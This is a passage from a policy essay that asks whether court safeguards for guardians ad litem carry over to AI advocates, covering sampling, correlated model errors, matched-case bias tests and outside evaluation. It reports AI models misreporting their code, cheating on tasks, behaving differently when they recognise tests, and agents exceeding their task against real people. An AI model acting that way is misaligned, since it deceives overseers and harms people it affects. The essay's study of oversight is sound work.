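There is some evidence for this worry. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who work with the British government's AI Security Institute, write that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. The blogger peralice (2026) gives a small example in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solution to a programming task using slightly different numbers from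 those in its code. This hid what the solution did, even though nobody had paid the model to misreport its work.

A defender of the comparison can point out that many of the courts' safeguards work whatever the advocate's motive. Cross-examination exposes a GAL who never visited the father's home, whether the GAL was lazy, bribed or confused. Safeguards like this, which examine what an advocate did, should transfer to AI fairly well. Rules that remove a known reason for disloyalty, such as a ban on appointing relatives, will cover only the companies' temptations.

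### No judge to persuade

Unlike a GAL, who has to persuade a judge, a shopping agent can buy things without anyone's approval. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for disloyal agents, may all fail when an agent acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions that people can't interpret. Reviewing two million purchases for ten minutes each would take about 333,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 170 people.

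Desai and Riedl reply to Kolt that software can make monitoring easier than it is between humans. When an AI agent orders from a shop, it sends the request through an interface the shop controls, so the shop can record it. A GAL's phone calls leave no similar record.

Nobody has to review every purchase either. Two people could check a random 1%, or 20,000 purchases. If the agent overpaid in 5% of cases, they would find about 1,000 examples, more than enough to reveal the problem, but only after the buyers had paid. Checking afterward is acceptable for small losses that a company can refund, but it doesn't help a patient who has already had the wrong operation. Decisions like that need someone who can say no beforehand, as a judge can.

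Many AI advocates have nobody in the court's role, so the argument's conclusion holds only if someone first creates a substitute for the court.

### One advocate for a million people

Suppose a million savers, split evenly among 10,000 human advisers, want advice on a new account with a penalty hidden in the small print. Each adviser has a 2% chance of missing the penalty, so about 200 will miss it and about 20,000 savers will get bad advice. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, the number of savers affected will almost always be between 15,000 and 25,000.

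Now suppose that one AI model advises everyone and also has a 2% chance of misreading the clause. There is a 98% chance that nobody suffers and a 2% chance that all million savers do. The average is still 20,000. But if each victim loses $500, the worst case costs $500 million instead of about $12 million. (Real models vary from one conversation to the next, so a failure would rarely be this complete.)

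In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think people worry too much about everyone using the same algorithm. Their main example is hiring. Critics say that if every firm uses the same algorithm, an applicant it rejects will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up jobless whether firms use one algorithm or many.

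Kim and colleagues simulated part of this with a market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Hedden and Raghavan could fairly reply that an interview is worth little if it doesn't lead to a job.

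Their reply works less well for advocates, because the number of victims isn't fixed. If a GAL wrongly rejects Ruby's aunt, no other child gets a home as a result. But Hedden and Raghavan also point out that biases are easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions, and this does apply to advocates. A million savers with the same complaint would be hard to ignore, and one update could prevent the mistake from recurring, whereas someone would have to find and retrain the 200 careless advisers one by one.

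They also concede that a diverse set of algorithms contains information that a single one lacks, and suggest combining several into one, though they doubt whether this is practical. The results for language models are discouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the nine were worth:

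*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, *n* is 2.18. Even with a thousand models, *n* could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.79.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten AI judges, whose votes contained as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes. Changing the model family or prompt style didn't eliminate the shared errors.

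GALs also make forecasts, such as how likely further abuse is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. Averaging their forecasts would not remove an error they share.

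These figures give a rough idea of what a second advocate is worth. Suppose that each of two advocates misses an important fact in 20% of cases. The chance that both miss it is

*p*² + φ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is 0.2. The table borrows the correlations from the studies, which measured them on other tasks.

| Source of the second opinion | φ | Chance that both miss the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A fully independent advocate | 0 | 4% |
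| A human, if advocates resemble human forecasters | 0.2 | 7% |
| A different model, at Kohli's average | 0.39 | 10% |
| A different model, at Spiro's average | 0.77 | 16% |
| A copy that makes exactly the same mistakes | 1 | 20% |

Human advocates aren't independent either, so the gap between people and AI is smaller than warnings about shared errors suggest. At the average Kohli reports, a second model would still halve the number of missed facts. Most of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors, so there is little reason to expect newer models to fix the problem.

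The study of Colombian law suggests that the courts' method, in which two sides argue before someone who can check what they say, is a better way to use several models than counting votes. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Voting often discards that answer, but a person who could look up the statute might recognize it. A second model told to look for mistakes in the first one's advice might also find more of them than one that only answers the same question.

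### The same case with one fact changed

An AI system can start afresh each time it judges a case, so a tester can change one fact, such as giving Ruby a different aunt, and see whether the system's recommendation changes. Ruby's GAL can't be tested this way, because the GAL would remember the first aunt.

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 fictional files about children like Ruby. The system reads each file twice, once with a white aunt and once with a Black aunt, with nothing else changed. Its recommendation changes in 90 files. In 70 of these it recommends the aunt only when she is white, and in 20 only when she is Black. If the changes were random, the split would be close to 45 and 45, and one this uneven would almost never occur. The system therefore recommends Black aunts 5 percentage points less often than white aunts.

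Testing one human GAL for the same bias would be nearly impossible. A GAL with 30 cases a year, half of them involving Black relatives, would need about 50 years to produce enough recommendations to detect a 5-point gap. Even then, the children's circumstances would differ in so many ways that nobody could be sure race caused the gap.

Hedden and Raghavan's point about finding bias is strongest here, because an afternoon of testing could reveal a flaw that affects a million people. The tester could also check whether the advice changes when the aunt is poor, or when the child says she wants to go home. But this method measures only whether the system treats similar cases alike. A system that ignored every child's wishes would pass, because it would ignore them for children of all races.

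### When the model recognizes the test

Matched cases can mislead a tester if the system behaves differently during tests. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones at recognising tests within a few months.

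Suppose the system with the 5-point bias treats aunts equally whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes nine tests out of ten. The measured gap would shrink to half a point, or about five files in 1,000. The tester would attribute this to chance and approve the system. Matching the files doesn't help, because both versions look equally artificial.

A model can consider whether something is a test without acting on it, though. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, these numbers don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

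A small experiment by peralice gave models a programming task designed to tempt them into cheating, and compared prompts with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated about as often either way, at 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that a new version of a model can cheat less when told that a task is from a benchmark, even if the previous version did not.

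*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect from a system that behaves well only for inspectors. Test results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed their results substantially, and telling them the wrong purpose pushed the results in the opposite direction. Peralice's line may have had such a large effect because it named what the benchmark measured.

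Testers can try to make their cases more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test conditions that none of the models could reliably distinguish from real use. Those models predate Mythos 5.2, though, which might be able to tell the difference. Testers could also start from real requests, with the users' permission, and change one fact in each. Or they could compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Similarly, a supervisor of GALs would compare what a GAL does on an accompanied visit with old files showing what the GAL did unobserved, because the GAL may behave better when the supervisor is there.

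Mistaking reality for a test can do harm too. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's constitution for Claude advises it to behave "as if the consequences may be real" even when it suspects a test. If a model reliably did this, matched cases would also become trustworthy again.

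### Which remedies carry over

| Remedy | Verdict | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Independent appointment | Carries over with changes | The person choosing has to examine the developer as well as the deployer |
| A limited role | Carries over | Controls outside the model should enforce the limits |
| Separate counsel | Carries over with changes | The second advocate should use a different model, and someone must be able to act on its objections |
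| Loyalty rules | Carries over with changes | The duty has to bind the companies, because it fails as a rule for the software |
| Outside evaluation | Carries over with changes | Evaluators need guaranteed access and tests that resemble real use |

Under independent appointment, a board of patients, instead of the hospital's managers, could choose the assistant that explains treatments, which would stop the hospital from picking one that favors its own services. But when a judge replaces a guardian ad litem, the child gets someone with different judgment as well as different loyalties. The patients' board has only a few developers to choose from, and their models tend to make the same mistakes. People who can already judge and choose their own assistant don't need this remedy.

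**A limited role.** Limits on software, such as the spending limit on an agent's card, can be firmer than a court order, but they have to be enforced outside the model. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs of a cybersecurity exercise, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring the agents as they worked.

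**Separate counsel.** Giving Harold his own copy of the model that represents Dana can solve divided loyalty but does much less to prevent shared mistakes. If one copy overlooks the expense of repairing a slipping gearbox, the other probably will too. Harold is therefore better off with a different company's model, and better still with a mechanic. Separate counsel also can't help people nobody can identify, such as the diner who lost a table to a reservation bot.

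Desai and Riedl point out that computer scientists now design agents without duties of loyalty or rules on conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include both when they train models to follow human values. That could help, but developers would be relying on training to remove problems that training sometimes causes. Fines can deter companies but not software, so the law should also require companies to look for disloyal behavior in their agents and fix it. This duty should apply whether the behavior came from a sponsor's contract or from a reward for sounding confident, because a law that covered only secret commissions would still allow an agent to hide its doubts.

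**Outside evaluation.** Matched cases could make outside evaluation more powerful for AI than it has ever been for GALs, but the evaluators currently depend on the companies they evaluate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause serious harm. The three reviewers work for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and they based their review entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, though it did neither. A judge would not let a father decide whether a GAL's report about him reached the court.

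Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this, since it is trying to become such an evaluator. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the first experiments with this approach, a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's internal tests.

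An evaluator inside the company will see much more than METR's reviewers did. But Transluce had to negotiate its terms with OpenAI, and an evaluator that hopes for another invitation is like a lawyer who gets every case from one judge. A regulator could assign evaluators to companies and guarantee their access, much as Ireland's new service assigns GALs to children. The regulator would have to recruit enough evaluators first, or some models would wait for one, as some Irish children have waited for a GAL.
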